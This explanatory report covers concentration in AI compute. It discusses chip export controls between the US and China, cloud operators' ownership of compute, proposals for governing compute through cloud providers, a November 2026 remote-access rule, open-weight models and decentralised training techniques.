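Governments have used the chip supply chain more deliberately. In October 2022 the United States began to require licences for selling advanced AI chips, and the equipment to make them, to China. The rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American tools or software. TSMC's factories are in Taiwan, but they depend on equipment from American firms such as Applied Materials and Lam Research, so the United States can claim jurisdiction over the chips they make. ASML's machines also contain American parts, and the Dutch government has never let the company ship an EUV machine to China.

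Chips are harder to control than bank messages or email accounts. SWIFT can disconnect a bank that it has served for years, but Nvidia cannot easily take back or disable an ordinary chip once it has sold it. A buyer that expects a ban can stockpile chips, buy through a front company, or rent chips in another country. EUV machines are easier to control because ASML sells only a few dozen a year, knows where each one is, and must keep supplying the parts and engineers they depend on.

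The United States also repeatedly changed which chips it banned from sale to China. Nvidia responded to the first rules with the H800, which kept most of the banned chip's computing speed but exchanged data with other chips more slowly. The US government banned the H800 in late 2023. DeepSeek trained a model on about 2,000 H800s, and its success surprised many American investors in January 2025. In April 2025 the government stopped sales of the H20, a weaker successor, but it allowed them again that summer in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the considerably stronger H200.

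By then, China's government was discouraging Chinese companies from buying American chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in October 2025 that the company's share of China's market for advanced accelerators had fallen from 95% to zero. Huang had spent years cultivating the governments in Washington, Taipei and Beijing so that Nvidia could keep selling in China, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The Ring of Global Compute and the Limits of Chip Export Controls* (2026), but that effort collapsed when he abruptly resigned on 12 November 2026.

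American export controls have made computing power scarcer in China. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In June 2025 a senior American export official, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler was defending the policy, so his estimate may have been too low.

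It is harder to say how much of the American lead the controls explain. The United States had almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters in May 2025, according to figures that Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite. But Italy, Australia and South Korea, which can all buy Nvidia's chips, had no major cluster publicly known to be operating. Money and fast construction evidently matter a great deal too. The controls also did not stop DeepSeek, though it might have done more with more chips.

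China has responded partly by building substitutes. SMIC, its largest contract chipmaker, uses older lithography machines to print fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and spoils more chips. A Huawei phone with a processor made this way went on sale in 2023. In 2024 the government set up a chip investment fund of ¥344 billion, about $47 billion. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made a working chip. According to Reuters, people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for a working chip, more than ten years after China first failed to get an EUV machine in 2019.

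China also controls chokepoints and has used them. In 2023 it began requiring licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips and power electronics, and in April 2025 it added several rare earths. That October it announced much wider controls, including on batteries, but suspended them a month later as part of a truce with the United States. The IEA says data centres need these minerals for their power equipment and need batteries to smooth out sudden swings in demand. Each country can therefore hurt the other by restricting exports, which may limit the restrictions either imposes.

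The memory shortage could weaken the controls further. In August 2026, *Memory shortages squeeze smartphone shipments* (Liang 2026) cited reports that Apple and Samsung were considering buying memory from Chinese suppliers. If they did, Chinese manufacturers would gain income and experience in ordinary memory that could help them make HBM, which the United States has tried to keep from them since December 2024.

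### The case that AI repeats the internet's history

The upper layers of AI are fairly open. Researchers at Google published the design behind today's language models in 2017, the main programming tools are free, and many developers release open-weight models. As these layers became easier to copy, profits moved to the chips, which fits Christensen's rule about neighbouring layers. Free tools and published designs also created more companies that needed accelerators.

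Until the 1980s, most companies that designed chips also made them. Manufacturers and designers then agreed on rules describing what a factory could print, so a company that followed them could design a chip without owning a factory. TSMC, founded in 1987, built its business on this division of labour. Thousands of firms, including Nvidia, could now design chips, and one manufacturer could combine their orders to pay for factories that few of them could have filled alone.

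Spreading chip design across many companies helped to concentrate manufacturing in a few. Each manufacturer writes its own design rules instead of following an open standard, so a design made for TSMC needs expensive changes before Samsung can produce it. But the mechanism resembles the split between Ethereum's validators and block builders, which also left block building to a few specialists.

Komaitis (2026), in *How AI Reverses the Political Logic of the Internet*, links the two histories more directly, arguing that AI grew out of an already concentrated internet. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon controlled much of the internet's cloud capacity, search and social media when AI arrived, and they used the profits, data and customers from those businesses to build it.

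### The case that capital did it

Komaitis's main argument, however, is that the two technologies are opposites. The internet became concentrated even though nobody owned its open protocols, and those protocols, such as the ones for email, still let people leave the dominant providers. The most powerful AI systems, Komaitis writes, have been closed, centralised and expensive from the start. Komaitis acknowledges open-source models but treats them as exceptions, which understates how many people use them. The argument is stronger for chips than for models, because making chips requires a factory, which can't be downloaded like an open-source model.

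In *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime*, Herrera (2026) proposes a causal chain that begins with capital, which pays for the infrastructure that determines what AI systems can do. Herrera offers this as a conceptual framework and does not test it with data, but the amounts of money involved make it plausible. According to the IEA, the largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025 and were expected to invest 75% more in 2026, and five of them now spend more than the world invests in oil and gas production.

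The order of events is the best evidence that capital caused this concentration. ASML's monopoly, TSMC's lead and the three-way division of the memory market all existed before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, so openness in AI cannot have caused them. About two dozen companies could make the most advanced chips in the early 2000s, but each new generation of factory cost more than the last, and companies dropped out one after another until three were left.

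High-bandwidth memory (HBM) has an open standard, published by the industry body JEDEC, and this helps Nvidia play its three suppliers off against one another. But a series of gluts, in which prices fell below costs, had reduced the memory business to three large manufacturers well before AI companies bought much from it. Germany's Qimonda went bankrupt in 2009 and Japan's Elpida in 2012. Those gluts are one reason the surviving manufacturers are slow to build new factories now.

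Neither account covers everything, but capital explains much more of the concentration in hardware. Separating chip design from manufacturing probably sped up concentration at TSMC. Without that separation, each designer would have had to pay for its own factory, and there would almost certainly be fewer designers and perhaps no more manufacturers than there are now. Intel designed and made its own chips for decades and still fell behind as costs rose.

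AI and the internet share the economics of large fixed costs. These costs explain why few companies can mine Bitcoin profitably and why few can afford a $30 billion factory, whether or not the system that relies on them is centralised. AI compute is therefore weak evidence that decentralisation causes concentration. It is little better as evidence that decentralisation fails to prevent concentration, because nobody designed chipmaking to be decentralised, whereas the founders of Bitcoin and the engineers of the IETF did design their systems that way.

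## AI compute: cloud operators and the governments behind them

A few American companies buy most of the chips this supply chain produces. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, rent almost all of the hardware they use.

Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power, equal to roughly 5 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that came from TPUs, the accelerators Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any of the largest American owners. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

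The Herfindahl–Hirschman index for these owners is at least 0.11. Google's one-quarter share contributes 0.06, and the other four companies' 46% adds at least 0.05, even if they split it equally. The true figure is probably well below 0.18, the US threshold for high concentration. Ownership of AI compute is therefore much less concentrated than the manufacture of the chips.

### Landlords, investors and rivals

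Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025. The table adds the main owners of the hardware, because owning chips is different from using them.

| Developer | Compute used (H100 equivalents) | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
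| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | SpaceXAI itself, now part of SpaceX |

These are rough estimates. The range for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million, so it may have used more than OpenAI.

Together the five used about 6 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 20 million in the world. Some of the rest were probably not running yet, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts chips from delivery, which can come months before a data centre switches them on. Google and Meta also use a lot of compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI thinks the top developers could take a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years.

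A developer can grow faster by renting computing capacity than by building it. OpenAI's computers drew about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.

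Some of the money that cloud operators invest in AI developers comes back to them as payment for cloud services. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed at the same time to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic by late 2024, and Google is also an investor in Anthropic. In a January 2025 study, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission found that these partnerships required developers to spend much of the investment on the investor's own cloud. They warned that the deals could make it harder for developers to switch cloud providers and could give cloud operators sensitive technical and business information that other companies cannot get.

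The same cloud operators compete with their tenants. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft all build large AI models, and Google DeepMind's compete directly with Anthropic's. SpaceX owns a competing lab but now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Cloud operators also sell their tenants' models to businesses. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for customers, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

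A cloud operator's power over a tenant depends on how quickly the tenant could replace it. Few companies have several hundred thousand spare accelerators, and software written for Google's TPUs needs changes before it will run on Amazon's or Nvidia's chips. A sudden eviction could therefore set a developer back by months. But OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long-term contracts, which an operator cannot simply abandon. And if Google evicted Anthropic, it would lose a large customer and some of the value of its investment in the company.

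An operator is more likely to use this power when it allocates new chips between its own lab and a rival's. It can favour its own lab without breaking any contract. Developers have tried to protect themselves by using several suppliers. OpenAI began using Oracle and CoreWeave as well as Microsoft, and Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026 instead of only renting them.

### Where the data centre is, who runs it and whose chips it uses

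A cloud operator's home government may have power over the operator's data centres in other countries. *AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) divides a country's control over compute into three levels: the location of the data centre, the nationality of the company that operates it, and the nationality of the company that supplied its accelerators.

Suppose an American cloud operator runs a data centre near Paris with Nvidia chips. France can inspect the building, tax it or cut off its electricity. The United States can order the operator, for instance, to hand over data or close an account, and can decide whether it gets more chips. If a French company takes over the data centre, authority over the operator passes to France, but replacement chips still come from Nvidia.

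Hawkins and colleagues counted the cloud regions of major public operators, where a region is a group of data centres that an operator sells as one location. They found 225 regions, of which 132 had accelerators, in 33 countries. Most countries therefore host none of these operators' accelerators and have to rent them from abroad. The count does not show how much compute each country has, since a region with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with a hundred thousand.

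The figures for chips are more lopsided. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The American figure is close to the five companies' 71% share of ownership, but the two measure different things, because those companies also build abroad and other companies own chips in the United States.

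Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, studied who operates data centres outside the United States. International law generally lets a state claim authority over what happens on its territory and over what its nationals, including companies, do abroad. A state can therefore claim authority over how one of its companies runs a data centre in another country. Both the United States and China have laws that oblige their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

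The researchers searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them. Existing and planned investment in these projects totals $360 billion. The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it, and excluded companies that supplied only money or hardware.

| Operator | Share of all projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
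|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic (outside China) | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign | 12% | about 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies were the only identified operators, by value, in 26 countries, mostly in the Americas, Europe and the Middle East. Chinese companies were the only identified operators in eight, including Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh.

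The US share by value would be 48% if none of the unidentified operators were American and 84% if all of them were. The jump from 18% of projects to 48% of value suggests that American companies run the larger data centres, though it could also arise partly because they publish their budgets more often.

Investment value is also only a stand-in for computing capacity. A dollar buys more capacity where construction labour is cheap, and a company that orders chips in bulk may get a discount. The sample has gaps, particularly in China, where public information is scarce. The researchers began by asking an AI search tool whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", which probably skewed the sample towards projects that governments had promoted. They stopped collecting data in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent construction.

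Even with these limits, the study is good evidence that a data centre's location can be a poor guide to who controls it. If a country pays for a local data centre to escape foreign authority, a foreign government may still have authority over it through its operator. That legal claim does not guarantee control, however. Richardson and colleagues note that the host country may make a competing claim, and that the outcome depends on which government can enforce its orders and whether the company cooperates.

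### Why governments can regulate compute

Some researchers see this concentration as useful because it could help governments enforce AI safety rules. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known statement of this idea. It argues that four properties make compute easier to govern than data and algorithms, the other main technical inputs to AI.

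Compute is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips in one or more large data centres that draw a great deal of electricity. It is also excludable, meaning a supplier can keep someone from using it. When one person uses a chip, less of it is left for everyone else, whereas anyone with a copy of a dataset can make another in minutes. Compute can also be measured, and a small number of companies control several steps in its supply.

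The calculation behind "quantifiable" is simple. The number of operations in a training run is roughly

chips × peak operations per second × share of the peak achieved × seconds

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model on 10,000 H100s for 90 days. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision commonly used for training, and in practice might reach 40% of that. The training run then takes about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk". A cloud operator knows how many chips a customer rented and for how long, so it can make a fair estimate of the operations used without seeing the customer's data or code.

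Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use these properties. They could learn who is building advanced AI, for example through an international register of chips. They could steer compute towards beneficial projects. They could also enforce prohibitions, perhaps by limiting how many chips can be networked together or by requiring several parties to approve a risky training run. Some of these ideas still need fundamental research, and the contributors disagree about which would be desirable.

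*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving much of this work to cloud operators, in four roles. As a securer, an operator protects its customers' models from theft and its own machines from attack. As a record keeper, it records who its customers are and how much compute they use, much as a bank records accounts and large transfers. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are doing what they reported. As an enforcer, it restricts or ends service to customers that break the rules.

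Heim and colleagues argue that cloud operators can usually tell training from everyday use of a model with information they already have. For example, a developer that rents 10,000 chips might tell its regulator that it is only running an existing model for customers. If the chips were exchanging data in the pattern typical of training, the operator could notice and report the discrepancy.

The United States began to adopt the record-keeping role in October 2023, when President Biden ordered rules that would require American cloud operators to report foreign customers training very large models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A year later, a rule on chip exports to China included a narrower version of the idea (Federal Register, 2026). Its licence conditions require the recipient to run "rigorous Know Your Customer" checks to keep unauthorised parties from using the chips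 remotely.

The proposal works best when the operator and the developer are separate companies. In the December 2025 estimates, three labs whose parent companies own large fleets of chips (Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and SpaceXAI) accounted for just over half of the compute used by the five leading developers. Google, for example, would have to keep records on its own lab and, if necessary, cut it off. A developer that rents compute could also split its work between several clouds, and each operator would then see only part of it unless the operators shared their records.

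### The rule of November 2026

The most forceful use of cloud operators so far has concerned export controls rather than safety tests. American controls made it hard for Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's best chips, but did not generally stop them from renting the same chips in other countries. In early November 2026, Moonshot AI, the Beijing company that develops the Kimi models, was reportedly looking for remote access to Nvidia chips in Europe (Hess, 2026, *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*).

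On 19 November a new rule from the US Commerce Department closed much of that gap. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security presented it as a way to align controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers subsidiaries elsewhere whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

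"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s. OpenAI was using roughly 2,300 times that much at the end of 2025. Data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't stay under the limit by splitting a Chinese customer's work between buildings.

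The rule also applies if the owner of chips already abroad starts using them for Chinese customers above the limit. Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The United States can refuse to let an operator buy the next generation of chips, even though it cannot easily take back those already in a data centre in Frankfurt. Because accelerators lose value quickly, losing access to new ones is a serious threat to a business that rents them out.

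A European operator that has its own building in its own country is therefore still subject to American orders if it depends on American chips. In the three-level scheme, the supplier's government can override the control that the other two levels seem to provide. The rule gives that government more influence than a one-off sale would, because renters need continuing access, which an operator can end at any time.

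The rule also favours American cloud operators. It requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying companies based in the United States as long as the seller reports the transaction. An American operator in Malaysia can therefore get chips more easily than a Malaysian one. If more of the region's compute ends up with American operators as a result, the United States will gain a second way to control it.

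Within days, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed people who said Moonshot expected the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas compute. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027.

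The cancelled deal is stronger evidence than the forecast, which depends on Moonshot losing all overseas access. Z.AI was already late for other reasons, one being that American developers had become better at preventing distillation, the practice of training a model on another model's answers.

Moonshot may have had other sources of chips. In July, a White House official accused it of using banned Nvidia chips to build its Kimi K3 model, but Nvidia's chief executive disputed the accusation (Stan, 2026, *White House*). In November, *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that Moonshot had agreed to rent 32 servers with banned chips inside China. Moonshot disputes the documents. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal would cover only 256 chips, far fewer than a leading developer needs.

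Enforcement depends on knowing who the real customer is. The Business Times mentions a report that a company called Speedmatrix was operating Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre on behalf of Alibaba, the Chinese technology group. A chip seller that sees only the data centre's name, or only Speedmatrix's, may not know that it needs a licence. To apply the rule reliably, operators would have to do much of the record keeping and verification that Heim and colleagues proposed.

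### The dispute over compute governance

Supporters of compute governance want to keep this chokepoint because they see few other places to stop a dangerous project. If a developer began training a banned kind of model, officials could not take back the published research it was using, but they could have its cloud operator switch off the chips. Checking a dozen large operators is also much easier than checking every company that might build a model.

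The critics' most serious worry is that governments would use their power over compute for purposes other than safety. The November rule supports this worry because its limits depend on where a customer's parent company is based and how much compute the customer uses, so a careful Chinese developer faces the same limits as a reckless one. The sanctions on the International Criminal Court also show a government using its authority over companies to pressure an institution it opposes. The rule shows that cutting off compute can change a developer's plans, but not that governments would use this power only for safety.

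The roles proposed for cloud operators would make such pressure more precise. As record keepers and verifiers, operators could identify a particular company, and as enforcers they could cut off only that company.

Sastry and colleagues accept that compute governance could concentrate power. They recommend legal and procedural safeguards for every control, regular reviews of which chips need controlling, and restrictions on compute only where acting after harm occurs would be too late. Requiring several parties to approve the use of a control would also make it harder for one government to abuse it. Supporters can also argue that governments already control compute for their own ends, so giving up on safety rules would not remove the danger. This argument is reasonable for export controls but weaker for new monitoring systems, which would give governments abilities they do not yet have.

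On surveillance, supporters reply that an operator needs to know only the customer's identity, the number of chips and the hours of use, and that the rules should exempt small users. That would protect most people, because someone asking a chatbot for medical advice would never come near a threshold for training runs. Rival developers would be less well protected, because the size and timing of a training run can reveal when a competitor's next model is coming. Google, for example, would hold such records about Anthropic. Cloud operators already have some of this information, so a regulator could leave rivals better protected than they are now by forbidding operators to share it with their own AI labs.

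Critics also fear that the rules would protect today's largest companies. Jeremy Howard, a founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) that strict licensing and surveillance of AI models would concentrate power in the few organisations with full access to them, and that governments should regulate how people use AI instead of how they develop it. Part of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it falls harder on small firms. If that part were $5 million a year, it would take 10% of the revenue of a cloud operator with $50 million in sales, but only 0.01% for one with $50 billion. Five of the 19 contributors to Sastry and colleagues' paper were affiliated with OpenAI, which could gain from rules that burden smaller rivals, though the paper warns about this kind of concentration.

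A high threshold answers much of this objection, since only companies that host or carry out the largest training runs would have to comply. But it becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute. If the compute needed to reach a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years, well below the EU's current threshold. Sara Hooker, in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too fast for fixed thresholds to work well. Lowering the threshold each year would catch more of the dangerous models, but it would also cover more small companies and require more monitoring.

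Supporters reply that the most capable models, whose risks people understand least, will probably still need the most compute. They also value having a few years' warning before others can match those models. This is a good reason to monitor the largest training runs, but not to try to control every model that might do harm. Specialised models, such as some for military use, can be dangerous with little compute, and Sastry and colleagues agree that such models need other kinds of regulation.

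The case for keeping records of the largest runs is therefore stronger than the case for giving officials a general power to cut developers off. Records cover few companies and consist largely of information that cloud operators already have. A cut-off can ruin a developer before a court hears its case, and an executive agency can impose one quickly. The November rule took effect on the day it was published, while the public comment period runs until 19 January 2027.

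## Whether open-weight models and decentralised training get around the chokepoints

A business that doesn't want to depend on a closed model can download an open-weight one. Developers who don't want to depend on a cloud operator can train a model on machines pooled from many owners. Both approaches weaken some suppliers' power, but both still require someone to buy chips.

### What downloading a model changes

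An open-weight model is a large file of numbers. Once a business has a copy, the developer cannot raise its price, withdraw it or change how it behaves. The business can also keep its data on its own machines. The licence may still set terms. Meta's licence for Llama 3, for example, required any company with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission.

Running the model still takes chips. At the common size of two bytes per parameter, a model with 72 billion parameters fills 144 gigabytes of memory, and an Nvidia H100 holds 80. The business needs at least two H100s, and the calculations take additional memory. Rounding each parameter to half a byte shrinks the model to 36 gigabytes, so it fits on one H100, but the rounding usually makes the model slightly worse.

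Many businesses run open-weight models on chips rented from a hosting company. Any host can offer the same model, so hosts compete on price and customers can switch between them fairly easily. Customers no longer depend on one developer, but the hosts mostly buy from the same few chip makers.

Downloading a model also doesn't entitle the user to the next version, which matters because closed models keep improving. At the start of December 2026, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. In October, Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months. A six-month lag could matter a great deal to a company trying to find flaws in its software before attackers do, though a three-month lag may hardly matter to one that summarises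 documents.

The American limits on renting chips abroad could also slow Moonshot AI's development of Kimi, a model that people elsewhere download for free.

### The argument that "open" AI leaves power where it was

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West made the best-known case against relying on openness in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). Whittaker is president of the messaging app Signal.

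Widder, Whittaker and West object first to the word "open". Some companies use it for a model when they have published its parameters but not the data or code that produced it. Other developers publish nearly everything, but the three researchers argue that even this only lets outsiders inspect, reuse and adapt a model. Outsiders still lack the computing power, data, labour and access to customers that they would need to compete with the largest companies.

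They also argue that openness can strengthen those companies. Meta created PyTorch, a free set of programming tools that much of the AI industry uses. When outside developers build on it, Meta can easily adopt their improvements, and it can hire people who already know its tools. Companies also point to openness when they ask governments for lighter regulation.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had argued the opposite a few months earlier in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* (2024). He complained that Apple's rules had limited what Meta could build for phones, and argued that developers would want models that no supplier could take away or change. Meta could afford to give its models away because it did not make its money from selling access to them, which supports Widder, Whittaker and West's point about who benefits. But Zuckerberg was right that a supplier cannot take away or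 change a model that a developer has already downloaded.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, offers a less self-interested defence of open weights. They let many people decide what uses of a model are acceptable, rather than leaving that decision to the developer alone. They also allow research that requires access to the model's parameters.

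These replies are about power over people who use models, while Widder, Whittaker and West are mostly concerned with power over people who want to build them. Open weights considerably reduce the power over users but do much less to reduce the power over builders.

Marin, a project to build AI models in public, is a good test because it publishes its code, experiments and training logs, and so avoids the complaint about the word "open". In September 2026 it began training a model with 535 billion parameters, which it called the largest open training run in history, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The foundation of Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife, Lori, donated the computing power. Anyone can study how Marin's model was made, but a project of that size still needed a very rich donor whose money came from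 selling chips.

### Training over slow connections

Decentralised training tries to remove the need for such a donor, or for a cloud operator, by combining machines in many places. The difficulty is communication. During ordinary training, each chip processes some of the text and calculates a gradient, a list of small changes, one per parameter, that would improve the model's predictions. The chips average their gradients, all make the same changes and start the next step. According to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, they do this multiple times per second, which is practical inside a data centre but not over ordinary internet connections.

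In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo that needs far fewer exchanges between sites. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and trains it on different text for many steps without contacting the others. Each site then subtracts its new parameters from the old ones to find its total change. The sites average their changes, apply the result to the shared copy and begin another round.

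*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used a version of this method that also compresses what each site sends. Each site divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and sends only the 64 largest changes in each block. Each change takes 2 bits for its rounded value and 12 bits for its position, so a block takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, about 146 times less. The site saves most of what it left out and adds it to the next round's changes, so small but persistent changes are eventually sent.

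The table shows how long one site would spend uploading if the model had 72 billion parameters and each site could upload 110 megabits per second. As in Covenant-72B's training, about 17 sites would train the model on 1.1 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

| What each site sends | Size | Time per upload | Number of uploads | Total upload time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every change, after each step | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 165,000 | 110 years |
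| Every change, after 30 steps | 288 GB | 5.8 hours | 5,500 | 3.7 years |
| Compressed changes, after 30 steps | 2 GB | 2.4 minutes | 5,500 | 9 days |

The calculations themselves would take about 76 days at 20 minutes per round, so compression and fewer exchanges reduce the delay from unworkable to modest. Lidin and colleagues report an even shorter delay of 70 seconds per round, including downloads, with each "node" limited to uploading at 110 megabits per second. A single connection at that speed could not carry 2 GB in 70 seconds, so the limit probably applied to each chip rather than each site.

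When sites exchange updates less often, their copies of the model drift apart and training becomes less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) cites experiments in which going from one site to eight did as much harm as losing a third of the compute. If that trend continued, a run across 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a run in a single data centre to produce an equally good model.

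### The largest runs

A common rule of thumb is that a training run takes six operations per parameter per token. The last column below compares each run with that of Grok 4, a leading model of 2025, which took roughly 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train.

| Run | Parameters | Tokens | Sites and chips | Operations | Share of Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 sites, 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | 0.01% |
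| Consilience (Nous Research) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved participants | 3 × 10²³ | 0.06% |
| Covenant-72B (Covenant AI) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 sites at a time, 8 or more B200s each | 5 × 10²³ | 0.1% |
| Orion-100B (Macrocosmos) | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 48 A100s in 5 data centres | 7 × 10²⁰ | 0.0001% |

Frontier runs have grown since Grok 4, so all these shares would be smaller against a leading model of late 2026.

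Covenant-72B, completed in March 2026, is the strongest evidence that the method works at a useful scale. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, with four options per question. Llama 2 70B, which Meta had trained in the ordinary way on almost twice as much text, scored 65.6%, though Llama did better on several other tests. Consilience scored 24.2% on MMLU, about the same as random guessing.

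But Llama 2 came out in 2023. Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant-72B as a model that would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but seemed old-fashioned by 2026. Covenant's sites ran roughly 136 chips at a time, equivalent to a few hundred H100s, whereas OpenAI was using 1.74 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Covenant's was the largest volunteer-style network, but one donor supplied Marin's run with about five times as much training compute, counting only the 23 billion parameters that Marin's model uses for each token.

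Orion-100B has the most parameters in the table but used only about 1/700 of the compute that Covenant-72B did. It was a test of the system, which Macrocosmos stopped after two days because of the cost, and it did not produce a finished model. Victor reports in *Bittensor This Week* on another such test in May 2026, when Jon Durbin of the Chutes project trained a 176-billion-parameter model across four machines on the internet, also without producing a finished model. Claims about the "largest" decentralised run can therefore mean very different things.

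### Splitting the model between machines

Every site in Covenant's run had to hold the whole model, which required eight Nvidia B200 chips. In *Orion-100B*, Cruz estimates that renting them costs about $50 an hour and concludes that almost nobody could join, even though the rules let anyone try. The objection is sound, though Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, promotes a rival method.

In the rival method, each machine holds only a few of the model's layers. It processes some text and sends the intermediate results, called activations, to the machine with the next layers. Corrections then travel back through the machines. A participant in Orion-100B needed one A100, which rents for about $1.25 an hour. Orion ran at about 65% of the speed of similar chips in one data centre, although its machines had much faster connections than most homes have.

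This method sends data constantly instead of once per round. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin describes a 7.5-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, each on a different machine. At 100 megabits per second, sending the activations for a single piece of text from one layer to the next would take five seconds, and sending them through the whole model would take almost three minutes. Pluralis redesigned the model so that its activations could be compressed a hundredfold, reducing the transfer time to about 0.05 seconds per layer.

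Pluralis used this design to train a 7.5-billion-parameter model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics cards around the world. Participants left so often that some machines could average their changes with only a tenth of the other machines holding the same layers. Training still continued because the software accepted partial results and corrected the drift later.

Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, try to avoid most of this traffic by changing what each machine learns. In ordinary training, an early layer cannot be adjusted until every later layer has finished its calculations. BlockTrain divides the model into blocks of layers and gives each block a separate task, which is to recover the correct answer from the preceding text and a version of the answer blurred with random noise. Some blocks train on very noisy versions and others on cleaner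 ones. Once trained, the blocks run in sequence, starting from pure noise and removing more of it at each stage.

A machine can therefore train its block without waiting for the others. Toth and Oprisa tested this on a model with about 40 million parameters that predicts text one byte (roughly one letter) at a time. An ordinary model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 3.74 equally likely bytes, compared with 3.89 for BlockTrain. A shorter run, in which three machines exchanged 15 GB over the internet, reached about 6.1.

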